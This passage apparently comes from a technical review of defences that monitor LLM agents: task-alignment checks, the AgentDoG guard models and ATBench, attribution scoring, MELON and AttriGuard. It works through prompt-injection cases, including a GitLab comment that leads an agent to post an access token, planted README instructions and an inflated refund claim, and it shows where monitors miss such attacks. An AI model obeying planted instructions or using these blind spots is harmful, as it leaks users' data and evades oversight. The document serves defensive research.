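All of these checks need a request specific enough to compare actions with. If a user tells an agent to deal with her inbox, almost any email could justify paying, forwarding or deleting something. Jia and colleagues discuss a similar request, "Complete my to-do list tasks", where the instructions to pay a bill and buy groceries are on the list, and a check should allow both. But if an attacker adds a third item, Task Shield has little basis for rejecting it. Open requests should therefore produce more missed attacks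 and fewer false alarms than specific ones.

Neither Jia and colleagues nor Ning and colleagues separate their results by how open the request was. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) does so for other defences and for undefended agents. An undefended GPT-4o-mini agent was most vulnerable to fixed attacks when the request left the choice of action to outside content, which is also when an alignment check has the least to compare the action against. The attacks succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time on these requests, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 per cent on two more specific kinds.

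Ma and colleagues also tested Progent and DRIFT, which use the request to decide which tool calls to permit. Attack success stayed at or below 11 per cent even for the open requests, largely because the two systems often allowed the agent only to read. This strictness avoids misses but also blocks legitimate work, since an agent that can only read can't do much to manage an inbox.

### Detours

A shop may require the agent to log in before buying anything, and logging in may require a code sent by email. Opening the user's email then looks unrelated to the purchase. Task Shield and DeAction both allow for intermediate steps, but the language model still has to identify which actions are intermediate steps.

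DeAction sometimes flags actions that help with the task. In one of Ning and colleagues' examples, an agent that needed a terminal to copy a code repository closed a file window that was in the way, and DeAction flagged this as counterproductive. DeAction's prompt also tells it to treat any interaction with a random advert or pop-up as a departure from the task, even closing it. This is a sensible precaution against deceptive buttons, but it could stop an agent from closing a pop-up that covers the page it needs.

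Errors like these add false alarms. MisActBench doesn't label detours, so their share of DeAction's false positives is unknown. Task Shield's test on AgentDojo included few detours. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds.

Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that all require this. Even without attacks, a defence that chooses the permitted tools at the start cut GPT-4o's completion rate on these tasks from 53.3 to 8.3 per cent. Task Shield and DeAction should perform better because they evaluate each action in light of what has happened so far, but Li and colleagues tested neither.

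### Instructions the user wants followed

Suppose the user asks the agent to install some software by following the repository's README, the file that explains how to set it up. The task is then to follow the file's instructions, so any instruction planted there appears relevant, as *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) points out. In an example from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), an agent read a README carefully and then ran its setup script without checking what the script contained. A monitor that compares "run the setup script" with "follow the README" has no basis for blocking the script, whatever it does.

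In two examples from Ning and colleagues, the user asked the agent to download a dataset using a shared document, and DeAction approved actions that came from text an attacker had added to the document. They don't measure how often this happens. A monitor that distrusted every instruction in a file would block legitimate actions, so *AlignSentinel* (2026) trains its detector to separate instructions that fit the task from those that don't.

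An attacker can also keep the user's task and change one of its details. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, describe an agent that has to settle a refund. The authorised amount in the platform's records is $899.99, but the buyer claims in the submitted evidence that $1,074.99 is due. The user asked for a refund to be paid, so if the agent pays the larger sum, only the amount is wrong. In 90 cases of this type, a defence that restricts tool calls by policy only reduced the attack success rate from 17.0 to 15.4 per cent. Zhang and colleagues didn't test Task Shield or DeAction.

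One proposed check is whether a source has the authority to decide the matter it is trying to influence. A buyer has the authority to say why she wants a refund, but not to decide how much the platform owes her. In the proposal's cases, the user's request specifies which source has that authority. But a real request to follow a README rarely specifies how far the file's authority extends, so the monitor would have to guess.

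### The step where the agent left the task

A task-alignment check flags an action. In the GitLab run, it could flag step 4, one step before the leak, if the monitor judges that a summary doesn't require a diagnostic script. The user would learn that the agent had strayed from the task, but not necessarily why.

An agent can take an action the user didn't ask for even without an injection. Of the 1,000 misaligned actions in MisActBench, 438 involved no attacker. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) identifies 62 runs on office tasks in which GPT-4 took an action that the task didn't call for, because it chose the wrong tool or gave the wrong details. In over 87 per cent of those runs, the problem had started by the second step.

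DeAction looks for a cause only in the current screenshot. By step 4 the agent is working in the terminal, and the outsider's comment may no longer be on the screen. Finding it would then mean tracing the action back through the earlier steps. When Ning and colleagues had DeAction classify the misaligned actions it had caught, 96.2 per cent of those it attributed to a malicious instruction did have that cause. But it recognised only 70.6 per cent of the actions with that cause, so an alarm that doesn't report an injection doesn't rule one out.

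## How can a whole trajectory be judged and its failure diagnosed?

DeAction checks one action at a time, whereas AgentDoG judges the complete record of a run, including what the agent read many steps earlier. AgentDoG is a family of guard models that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released in January 2026.

*AgentDoG* defines two tasks. For detection, the model classifies a run as safe or unsafe, and a run is unsafe if at least one of its steps is. For diagnosis, the model takes a run already known to be unsafe and gives it three labels:

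diagnosis = (risk source, failure mode, real-world harm)

In one test case, a user asked an agent to read the latest email about a time-travel project. The email contained a patient number and a request for an appointment with a surgeon, and the agent began looking up that patient's appointments. AgentDoG output only the word "unsafe" for this run, without identifying the unsafe step, even though the definition of "unsafe" requires one.

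AgentDoG also reads only text. It can't judge the screenshots that many browser agents work from, unless some other program describes them in words.

### Source, failure mode and harm

Earlier lists of agent risks often include "prompt injection" and "unauthorised access" as separate types. Liu, Ren and colleagues argue that one run can involve both, because an injection is a way for a risk to enter and unauthorised access happens afterwards. An annotator with a single list would have to pick one. AgentDoG's scheme therefore uses separate sets of labels for how a risk enters and what happens afterwards.

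| Dimension | What it describes | Number of labels | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Where the risk came from | 8 | Malicious user request, indirect prompt injection, corrupted tool output, the agent's own faulty reasoning |
| Failure mode | How the agent went wrong | 14 | Over-privileged action, flawed planning, wrong tool parameters, unauthorised disclosure |
| Real-world harm | What damage followed | 10 | Loss of privacy, money or security, physical injury |

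Failure modes and harms are harder to tell apart from each other than from risk sources. The paper's introduction classes unauthorised access as a harm, while its section on the scheme treats it as agent behaviour. The paper lists disclosure as a failure mode, but its definition of privacy harm also begins with unauthorised exposure or disclosure. Its sample diagnosis, for an agent that tries to delete everything on a computer, gives a harm as the risk source and a failure mode as the harm.

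### The GitLab run, obeyed and refused

If the agent obeys the outsider's comment on GitLab and posts the access token, the risk source is indirect prompt injection and the harm is to privacy or security.

The failure mode is harder to choose because an annotator could defend any of three labels. "Unauthorized information disclosure" seems the obvious one, but the scheme lists it under output failures, defined as harm done by the agent's text without any tool or external action. The agent leaked the token by posting a comment, which is an external action. On a strict reading, a better fit is "unconfirmed or over-privileged action", or the misuse of a harmless tool in the wrong context, whose definition mentions privacy breaches. A model gets credit only for the label the annotator chose.

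If the agent reads the comment and ignores it, the run is safe and gets no labels. An operator who keeps only AgentDoG's output would then have no record of the attack.

The diagnosis of the unsafe run is also less specific than a page monitor's alarm. "Indirect prompt injection" tells the user what kind of text to look for, but not that it was the comment on issue 2. (AgentDoG has a separate attribution module for tracing an action to particular text.)

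### Training on generated runs

Real recordings of agents doing harm are scarce and often private, so Liu and colleagues generated their training data. No real tools were involved, because language models also wrote the tools' outputs. The process had four stages:

1. Draw one risk source, one failure mode and one harm at random, decide whether the run should end safely, and select some tools from a library of about 10,000.
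2. Have a planning model write a task, a sequence of steps and the exact point where the risk enters. For a safe run, the plan also describes how the agent defends itself.
3. Generate the user's request, the tool calls, the tool outputs and the agent's replies according to the plan. For a tool-related risk, the malicious content goes into a tool output at the chosen point.
4. Discard runs with broken formatting, missing steps or content that doesn't match the labels. An unsafe run must show the agent actually going wrong after the risk appears.

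Drawing the three labels independently gives 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 possible combinations, which ensures rare categories get some coverage. It also creates odd combinations, such as a jailbreak that leads to inefficient execution and harm to fairness. The fourth stage presumably removes many of these.

Liu and colleagues generated over 100,000 runs and kept about 52 per cent. (The first figure seems to be the total before filtering, in which case roughly 52,000 remained.)

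The safe runs are useful because they also contain a risk, which the agent notices and handles, so a model trained on them can't simply learn to flag every run that contains an injection. But judging by the description, the data includes few ordinary runs in which nothing suspicious happens, and those are most of what a deployed monitor would process.

More worrying, the generator ends each run with a summary of how the attack succeeded or failed, and this summary becomes part of the assembled trajectory. If the guard model's input includes the summary, the model could get the answer from it. The paper doesn't state whether the summaries were present during training and testing.

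Training itself was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model to make the correct answer more likely. With x as a run and y as its correct label, the quantity to minimise is

−∑ log P(y | x)

over all the training runs. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models, with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and made separate versions for detection and diagnosis.

### ATBench and its labels

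The same generator produced the 500 runs of ATBench, the benchmark on which older chat filters missed most unsafe runs. Liu and colleagues kept these runs out of the training data and drew the tools in them from a separate library, so a good score shows that AgentDoG can handle tools it wasn't trained on.

Four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and QwQ-32B) judged every run, and their majority verdict replaced the planned outcome as the label. Humans settled ties. All four models agreed on whether the run was safe in 273 cases. Human annotators checked a fifth of those and confirmed all of them. Two annotators independently reviewed the other 227 runs, and a third decided where they disagreed.

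### Verdicts on three benchmarks

Liu and colleagues also tested AgentDoG on two benchmarks built by other researchers. R-Judge has about 570 short records of agents working in areas such as programming, smart homes and the web. ASSE-Safety has 1,476 records and covers harm that no attacker intended, for instance when an agent reasons badly or invents a fact. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

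| Model | R-Judge | ASSE-Safety | ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 91.8 | 80.4 | 92.8 |
| The same model before training | 68.4 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.8 | 77.4 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.3 | 78.5 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.2 | 75.9 | 75.6 |
| ShieldAgent (see below) | 81.0 | 79.6 | 76.0 |
| PolyGuard | 54.3 | 56.3 | 73.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 63.8 | 56.3 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40.6 | 48.2 | 55.3 |

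The comparison with the untrained model is the best evidence that what AgentDoG learned from the generated runs generalizes. Accuracy rose by 31 percentage points on ATBench, but also by 23 points on R-Judge and nearly 20 on ASSE-Safety.

AgentDoG classified only 14 more runs correctly than GPT-5.2 on ATBench and about 6 more on R-Judge, where both Gemini models did better than either. The published precision and recall imply that AgentDoG missed 11 of ATBench's 250 unsafe runs and flagged 25 of the 250 safe ones, while GPT-5.2 missed 6 and flagged 44. The better choice depends on whether a missed attack or a false alarm does more harm.

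Liu and colleagues claim that AgentDoG "significantly outperforms all specialized guard models". This holds on R-Judge and ATBench, but on ASSE-Safety, ShieldAgent's accuracy is within a point of AgentDoG's and its F1 is higher (82.9 compared with 81.2).

Liu and colleagues also partly tested running a chat filter, ShieldGemma, on every message. ShieldGemma can't take in a full trajectory, so they gave it one exchange at a time and counted a run as unsafe if it flagged any exchange between the user and the agent. Its two versions caught 2.8 and 3.2 per cent of ATBench's unsafe runs. The test ignored flags on exchanges with tools, so it may understate what this approach could catch.

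### Two systems called ShieldAgent

The "ShieldAgent" in this table is almost certainly the judge model of that name, not the unrelated policy checker. For their results, Liu and colleagues cite Agent-SafetyBench, the agent benchmark that the judge model came with. Their prompt also fits the judge model, because it is a request for a verdict and an analysis of a conversation and contains no policies or rules.

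This confusion already appears in the literature. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which describes an enlarged version of the benchmark, reports an accuracy of 62.5 per cent for ShieldAgent and cites the policy checker. A later AgentDoG paper reports the same scores but cites Agent-SafetyBench instead. One citation must be wrong, probably the one to the policy checker, so these results are not reliable evidence of how well checking written policies works.

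### How often the diagnosis is right

The next table gives diagnosis accuracy, in per cent, on ATBench's unsafe runs. Chance is the expected score of a model that picks a label at random.

| Dimension | Chance | AgentDoG (4B) | GPT-5.2 | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | 12.5 | 82.0 | 41.6 | 41.6 (GPT-5.2) |
| Failure mode | 7.1 | 32.4 | 20.4 | 22.4 (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Real-world harm | 10.0 | 58.4 | 30.8 | 38.0 (Qwen3-235B) |

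All of AgentDoG's scores are far above chance, but some of its labels are much more useful than others. An operator can reasonably start an investigation from the risk-source label. The failure-mode label is wrong about two times in three, so at most 32.4 per cent of the runs can have all three labels right. If the errors are independent, about 16 per cent do.

Some of these errors may be matters of opinion. In one ATBench run, the user wanted an agent to congratulate the most active member of a work group by WhatsApp. A tool returned hidden commands, which the agent noticed and declined to follow. It then sent internal screenshots to an unverified number anyway and congratulated the wrong person. The official label for the harm is "functional and opportunity harm", a category for failures that the other harms don't cover. A model that answered "privacy" would be marked wrong, though sending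 those screenshots seems a good example of a privacy harm.

The scores also imply that either humans had to choose many of the diagnosis labels because the four models disagreed so often, or the models answered differently during the test. A label needs at least two of the four models' votes to win, so if votes had settled every label and the models had answered the same way in the test, they would have matched the labels at least half the time on average. The three that were tested matched the failure-mode labels only 20.4, 17.6 and 14.4 per cent of the time. Even a perfect score from DeepSeek, the fourth model, would bring the average to just 38 per cent.

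### Familiar runs and familiar judges

AgentDoG has an advantage on ATBench because the same generator produced both its training runs and the benchmark. The benchmark's tools don't appear in the training runs, but the ways the generator introduces risks and simulated agents flag them probably do.

Some of AgentDoG's competitors had an advantage too, because GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and QwQ-32B helped to label the benchmark they were tested on. On the 273 runs where the four labelling models agreed, their shared verdict is the official one. If all four made the same mistake, it would count as correct unless a human happened to check that run, and AgentDoG would be marked wrong for disagreeing.

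These advantages work in opposite directions for detection and may partly cancel out. AgentDoG scores 2.8 points higher than GPT-5.2 on ATBench and 3.0 points higher on ASSE-Safety, where neither advantage applies.

The shared generator probably matters more for diagnosis. AgentDoG had thousands of examples of how its developers use each label, while the general models had only the list of categories in their prompt. Familiarity with the labelling conventions may explain part of the gap in risk source (82.0 compared with 41.6 per cent). R-Judge and ASSE-Safety don't use the three-part scheme, so the paper has no outside test of diagnosis.

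### A harder ATBench

The enlarged ATBench is a stricter test. It has 1,000 runs, 497 of them unsafe, and the average run contains 3,950 tokens (words or parts of words), up from 1,520. Li and colleagues included runs in which a risk enters early but takes effect only several turns later. They also generated safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario, which makes the verdict harder to guess from the topic.

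Five people reviewed the whole benchmark. They changed only 5 safe-or-unsafe verdicts but made 165 corrections to the diagnosis labels, across 129 of the unsafe runs. Diagnosis labels evidently need much more human attention than verdicts do. When several labels were plausible, the annotators' rule was to choose the earliest factor that made the run unsafe as the risk source, the main unsafe behaviour as the failure mode, and the main consequence as the harm. In the GitLab run, this rule identifies the comment as the risk source because it came first, but it doesn't help much with choosing the failure mode.

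On this benchmark, the accuracy of AgentDoG's 4-billion-parameter model fell from 92.8 to 64.0 per cent. It still caught 88.9 per cent of the unsafe runs, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 61 per cent of the safe ones, up from 10 per cent. Its accuracy in identifying risk sources fell from 82.0 to 46.8 per cent.

GPT-5.2 also fell, from 90.0 to 69.0 per cent, so the new runs must be harder in general. Gemini 3 Flash did about as well as before, at 76.4 per cent. The length of the runs, the delayed risks and the paired scenarios all changed at once, and the published results don't separate their effects. But AgentDoG's drop of 29 points is the largest of the three, as one would expect if its earlier score depended partly on familiar patterns.

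The enlarged ATBench has no labels for individual steps, so it can't test whether a model can locate where a run went wrong. *StepGuard* (2026), a later guard-model paper, uses it for verdicts on completed runs.

### Choosing 1,000 training examples

The successor, *AgentDoG 1.5* (Liu, Li and colleagues, May 2026), reduced the training set to about 1,000 examples. The team again generated a large pool of runs, then had GPT-5.4 write out the reasoning that leads from each run to its verdict. They chose among the results using a method based on influence functions.

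An influence function estimates how one training example would change a model's behaviour, without retraining the model. The estimate uses gradients of the model's loss. The loss on an answer is high when the model assigns that answer a low probability. The gradient shows, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training on an example moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on that example.

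Liu, Li and colleagues started with a small set of target cases. Each had a good answer, which identifies the risk in a run, and a bad answer, which misses it. Let L₊ be the model's loss on the good answer and L₋ its loss on the bad one. Training should lower L₊ − L₋. With g as the gradient of that difference, h as the gradient for a candidate training example and η as the step size, one training step on the candidate has roughly this effect:

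change in (L₊ − L₋) ≈ −η (h · g)

The dot product h · g multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Suppose a model had only two parameters and g were (2, −1). A candidate with gradient (1, 0) would score 2, so training on it should make the good answer more likely relative to the bad one. A candidate with gradient (1, 3) would score −1, so training on it should have the opposite effect. The method keeps the candidates with the highest scores.

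With many target cases, g is a weighted average. The weight of each case is

p₊ / (p₊ + p₋)

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the model already gives to the good and bad answers, adjusted for length. If the good answer is three times as likely as the bad one, the weight is 0.75. Liu, Li and colleagues consider such cases easier to learn from and less noisy. The drawback is that the cases the model gets most badly wrong have the least say in what it learns next, and unusual attacks may well be among them.

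Influence functions normally also correct for the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes. The paper mentions curvature, but its published score is only h · g. The paper doesn't compare the chosen examples with 1,000 random ones from the same pool, so it's unclear how much the selection contributed. The reasoning from GPT-5.4 may account for much of the improvement.

Reinforcement learning then trained the model to diagnose failures. The model wrote eight answers for each run and earned separate rewards for correctly identifying the source, the failure mode and the harm. Adding up the rewards first would treat an answer that got only the harm right the same as one that got only the failure mode right, so the training method compares the eight answers on each label before combining the results.

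### AgentDoG 1.5 and GPT-5.4

The AgentDoG 1.5 models range from 0.8 billion to 8 billion parameters. The table gives results on the enlarged ATBench as percentages. The false positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Model | Accuracy | FNR | FPR | Source | Failure mode | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG (4B) | 64.0 | 11.1 | 60.6 | 46.8 | 16.5 | 40.6 |
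| AgentDoG 1.5, 0.8B | 60.3 | 31.4 | 47.9 | 65.7 | 18.4 | 44.9 |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 2B | 69.0 | 34.3 | 27.8 | 68.0 | 24.0 | 53.8 |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4B | 72.4 | 19.7 | 35.4 | 75.2 | 27.5 | 62.9 |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 8B | 70.9 | 18.8 | 39.4 | 72.9 | 24.6 | 52.5 |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4B unified | 78.4 | 24.3 | 18.9 | 24.1 | 9.5 | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 12.9 | 39.6 | 33.6 | 13.5 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.5 | 26.2 | 22.9 | 24.8 | 12.6 | 18.5 |

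The ordinary 4B model is nearly as accurate as GPT-5.4 and is small enough to run on a single graphics card. It raises slightly fewer false alarms than GPT-5.4 but misses 50 per cent more unsafe runs. On R-Judge it scored 92.2 per cent, compared with 93.3 for GPT-5.4 and 97.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Even the 0.8B model scores well above GPT-5.4 on all three diagnostic labels. The same doubt about labelling conventions applies, because the general models again had no training on the scheme. The best score for failure modes is only 27.5 per cent.

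The experimental "unified" model learned both tasks and has the highest accuracy in the table. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that learning to name the source, failure and harm helped it decide whether a run was unsafe. This explanation is strange because the model names the source correctly in only 24.1 per cent of cases, 51 percentage points below the ordinary 4B model, although they say they didn't tune it for diagnosis. It may have learned something useful from the diagnostic reasoning without learning to choose the right label, but the results don't establish that. For now, someone who wants both the best verdict and the best diagnosis needs two models.

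None of the models in the table seems reliable enough to use as an automatic judge. Even the unified model misses about a quarter of the unsafe runs and flags nearly a fifth of the safe ones.

### Versions for OpenClaw and Codex

A fixed list of labels goes out of date as agents gain new abilities. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three dimensions and adds labels for those two agents.

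OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that remembers things between sessions and can send messages through several services. ATBench-Claw therefore adds labels for contaminated memory, confusion about who sent a message, replies sent to the wrong channel and actions that bypass the user's approval. It also adds legal and record-keeping problems as a type of harm. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. For ATBench-Codex, Yang and colleagues added labels for instructions planted in a code repository, compromised software packages, destructive changes to the user's files and unsafe commands.

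Adding more labels can also make them overlap. For example, an instruction hidden in a repository's README is both an indirect prompt injection and a planted repository file. Annotators need a convention for choosing between the two labels, and a guard model has to learn it.

The OpenClaw and Codex versions each have 500 runs. The ordinary 4B model of AgentDoG 1.5 classified 84.0 per cent of the OpenClaw runs and 80.0 per cent of the Codex runs correctly, while the unified model reached 87.6 and 84.4 per cent. On OpenClaw, even the ordinary model was slightly more accurate than the best closed model tested. Labelling every OpenClaw run unsafe would give 59.2 per cent accuracy, because 296 of the 500 runs are unsafe.

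Liu, Li and colleagues gave AgentDoG 1.5 extra training on runs in the OpenClaw and Codex formats before measuring these scores. The scores therefore show that adapting the model to a known agent works well. The researchers present them as robust generalisation to new environments, but showing that would require testing the model on an agent it had no preparation for.

### Verdicts as a filter for training data

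A trajectory verdict can be useful even if nobody acts on it during the run. AgentDoG 1.5 can screen an agent's final reply, but it can also select examples for training safer agents. Liu, Li and colleagues generated 32,787 examples of agents handling a risk correctly, kept the 28,705 that passed its check, and trained a small agent on these mixed with ordinary tool-use examples.

The agent's score for harmful behaviour on AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious requests, fell from 57.5 to 20.3 per cent with the filtered examples, but only to 31.9 per cent with the unfiltered ones. The difference is indirect evidence that the verdicts are good enough to remove many faulty examples, and it doesn't depend on ATBench's labels.

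The safer agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. Its completion rate fell from 49.4 to 6.1 per cent, with or without the filter. Liu, Li and colleagues describe the filtering as better preserving the agent's ability to call tools, which held on a general tool-calling benchmark but not on AgentDyn. Training on ordinary tool use alone had already cut AgentDyn completion to 25.0 per cent, so the safety examples account for only part of the loss. Adding reinforcement learning, with AgentDoG 1.5 supplying the safety reward, raised completion to 22.8 per cent.

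## How can an unsafe action be traced to the text that caused it?

AgentDoG would probably label the GitLab leak "indirect prompt injection", but that label would apply to an instruction hidden in anything the agent had read. An investigator needs to find the injected sentence to delete the right comment and check which other agents have read it.

Tracing an action to the text that caused it also matters when there is no attacker. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer service agent that issued a refund when the customer had only asked about a late delivery. The agent's memory contained a record of earlier refunds that had earned high ratings. Someone who wants to fix the agent has to find that record, and the label "flawed reasoning", though fair, would not help them locate it.

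AgentDoG uses Qian and colleagues' attribution method. Earlier methods mostly looked for the point where a failed run went wrong, but this one also works on runs that ended well.

### Scoring the steps

The method treats every request, action and observation as a separate component. (AgentDoG calls these "steps", so its step 3 may be only the observation that followed the action in its step 2.) It shows a language model the run one component at a time and measures how likely the model finds the action under investigation, called the target action. With a as the target action and c₁ to cᵢ as the first i components, the score of component i is

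gain(i) = log P(a | c₁ … cᵢ) − log P(a | c₁ … cᵢ₋₁)

P is the probability the model gives to the exact text of the action. Its logarithm is negative, and values closer to 0 mean the action is more likely. A large positive gain means the action became much more likely once the model had that component.

The table applies this to step 5 of the GitLab run, where the agent posts the token. All the log-likelihoods are invented.

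| Newest component | log P(a) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | −130 | – |
| Everything from step 1 to the action of opening issue 2 | −128 | 2 in total |
| Page for issue 2, with the outsider's comment | −98 | 30 |
| Action of running the script | −95 | 3 |
| Script's output, with the token | −6 | 89 |

The script's output has the highest gain, although the attacker wrote none of it, because the target action contains the token and a model can't predict a random string that it hasn't seen yet. If the token has 20 random letters and digits, guessing it contributes about −83 to the log-likelihood. The outsider's comment comes second, so an investigator should look at several high-scoring components.

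### Scoring the sentences

The second stage scores each sentence x in the highest-scoring components. Let H be the run up to and including the component that contains x.

Drop(x) = log P(a | H) − log P(a | H without x)

Hold(x) = log P(a | x) − log P(a | H)

Drop measures how much support the action loses when the sentence is removed, and Hold measures how well the sentence supports the action on its own. Hold is usually negative because one sentence rarely supports an action as well as the whole history does. The final score is the sum of Drop and Hold.

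For the page with the outsider's comment, log P(a | H) is −98. The other values are again invented.

| Sentence | log P(a) without it | log P(a) from it alone | Drop | Hold | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature request | −98 | −133 | 0 | −35 | −35 |
| The outsider's reason for asking | −100 | −128 | 2 | −30 | −28 |
| The outsider's instruction to post the token | −125 | −104 | 27 | −6 | 21 |

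The instruction scores highest by a wide margin. The term log P(a | H) cancels in the sum, which leaves

Drop(x) + Hold(x) = log P(a | x) − log P(a | H without x)

The score is positive when the sentence alone makes the action more likely than everything else in the run so far does.

### A résumé, a joke and a payment

*AgentDoG* illustrates the method with three cases. In one, an agent screens a job applicant's résumé, which contains an embedded instruction implying that the applicant has already passed. The agent then schedules an interview. The two highest-scoring components are the action that opened the file and the résumé text it returned. Within the résumé, the embedded instruction scores highest.

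Another agent following customer feedback on a company recommended buying its stock after reading a sarcastic comment. No one had planted the comment. Its words of praise scored high, while the complaint that made the sarcasm obvious scored much lower. The scores suggest that the agent reacted to the positive words and missed the sarcasm.

In the third case, a user asked an agent to send 200 RMB to Zhang Wei through WeChat. A search returned three contacts with that name, and the agent assumed the user meant the coworker. *AgentDoG* compares the scores from its 4-billion-parameter model with those from the same model before safety training. Both models gave clearly positive scores to the user's request, the search and the list of contacts. The safety-trained model ranked the agent's assumption above the payment confirmation, while the base model ranked them in the reverse order.

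The scores only weakly support the paper's conclusion that safety training improves attribution. The base model gave the confirmation −0.20 and the assumption −0.26, both negative, so it identified neither as a cause. The target also seems to be the wrong action. A confirmation can't influence the payment it confirms, so the scored action was apparently the agent's closing message to the user. An investigator would want to know why the agent chose the coworker, which means using the payment as the target.

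### A test on eight runs

*AgentDoG* does not measure how often its attribution finds the right text. Qian and colleagues measured this for sentences on eight runs, only one of which involved a prompt injection. Five people marked the sentences most likely to have led to the agent's action, and only sentences that all five marked counted as correct.

The highest-scoring sentence was correct 93.75 per cent of the time, and the top three always included a correct one. A method that only measures the loss when a sentence is removed, essentially Drop without Hold, ranked a correct sentence first 81.25 per cent of the time. Both figures are multiples of one sixteenth, so they probably come from 16 components. If so, adding Hold raised the number of correct first choices from 13 to 15.

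The test covered only sentences in components that the method had already selected. Nobody checked whether it had selected the right components, which is the harder problem in a long agent run. The annotators marked what looked influential to them, but the model may have responded to something else. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) introduces a benchmark with annotated components, so researchers can compare how well different methods rank those components.

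### From a high score to a cause

An attribution score describes the model that computes it, which may not be the model that acted. Qian and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B for both, but AgentDoG's model scores runs that may come from a different agent. The payment case shows that attributions can differ even between two versions of one model.

An investigator often has to use a stand-in model, because companies that sell access to their models rarely provide the probabilities needed. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which removal scores from one model correlated at 0.94 with those from a model ten times larger. In the paper's own tests of smaller models as stand-ins for Gemini 3 Pro, models with more than 8 billion parameters caught most injections, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all. AgentDoG's models have between 4 and 8 billion.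 Catching injections is a different task from ranking sentences, but the result is a reason to distrust attribution from a very small model.

Repeated instructions also distort the scores. Suppose the outsider's comment gives its instruction twice. Removing one copy leaves the other in place, so the log-likelihood stays at −98 and Drop falls from 27 to 0. Hold is still −6, so the total is −6 instead of 21. That is still the highest total on the page, which shows why including Hold is useful. The component scores have no such safeguard, so if two pages carry the same instruction, the one the agent read first gets most of the gain and the other can look harmless.

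Text can score high when nothing is wrong with it. The agent in the résumé case had to open the file, and that action scored high. In one of Qian and colleagues' ordinary runs, a user asked two questions about a memo, and the questions and the lines that answered them scored highest, as they should in a good run.

Sometimes the highest-scoring text is something the agent wrote earlier. When a fitness agent recommended gentle exercises, its earlier reply about the user's knee injury scored highest. That reply was a response to the user, so finding the original cause means repeating the analysis with the reply as the target.

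A more direct test is to change the suspect text, run the agent again and see whether it still takes the action. Several monitors do something like this before every tool call and use the result to detect attacks.

### Rerunning the agent without the user's request

An action that serves the user should depend on the user's request. If the agent would take the same action without the request, something else it has read probably caused the action. MELON (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is based on this idea.

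Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, MELON runs the same model again on everything the tools have returned so far, but replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. MELON keeps a list of the tool calls from this second run. If the agent's proposed call closely resembles one on the list, MELON stops the agent before the call executes. The list matters because the agent may do some of the user's work before it turns to the attacker's task, while the second run starts on the attacker's task at once.

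At step 4 of the GitLab run, MELON's second run would receive the outsider's comment but not the request for a summary. If the second run also tried to execute the diagnostic script, MELON would raise an alarm before the script started.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo. With a GPT-4o agent, MELON cut the average success rate of four fixed attacks from 16.06 to 0.24 per cent. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed without attacks from 80.41 to 68.04 per cent.

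MELON raised false alarms on nine of the ordinary tasks (9.28 per cent). In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these were real security risks, not errors. They have a point, since an attacker could edit the list, but the monitor would still be blocking a task the user wants done.

Most of the attacks that MELON missed involved no harmful tool call. In about 73 per cent of 66 such cases, the attack succeeded through the agent's reply, for instance by persuading the user to buy something expensive.

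The word "provable" in the paper's full title refers to a version that averages the results of n different neutral prompts. If harmless actions have an average similarity of μ and the alarm threshold is θ, the chance of a false alarm is at most

exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and 100 prompts, the bound is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03 per cent, though the paper gives 0.018 per cent. The bound requires the prompts' errors to be independent, which is doubtful when one model reads the same text 100 times. Using 100 prompts would also take 100 extra runs per step, whereas the main experiments used one.

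### Rerunning it with weaker tool outputs

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse, keeping the user's request and weakening the tool outputs. A language model rewrites the outputs as information rather than commands. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. AttriGuard then has the agent choose its next action again. It allows the original tool call if the agent proposes it again. Otherwise, it blocks the call and warns the agent about a possible injection.

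The second run uses the agent's actual earlier actions, so the two runs can't diverge over many steps. The tool call doesn't have to match word for word. If the tool is the same but the details differ, another language model judges whether the call still fits the user's task.

The quantity that AttriGuard tries to estimate has the same form as Drop. For a tool call c, it is

log P(c | original run) − log P(c | run with weakened outputs)

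AttriGuard can't calculate this for closed models, so it only checks whether the call appears again. MELON is closer to Hold, because it checks whether the tool outputs alone are enough to produce the call.

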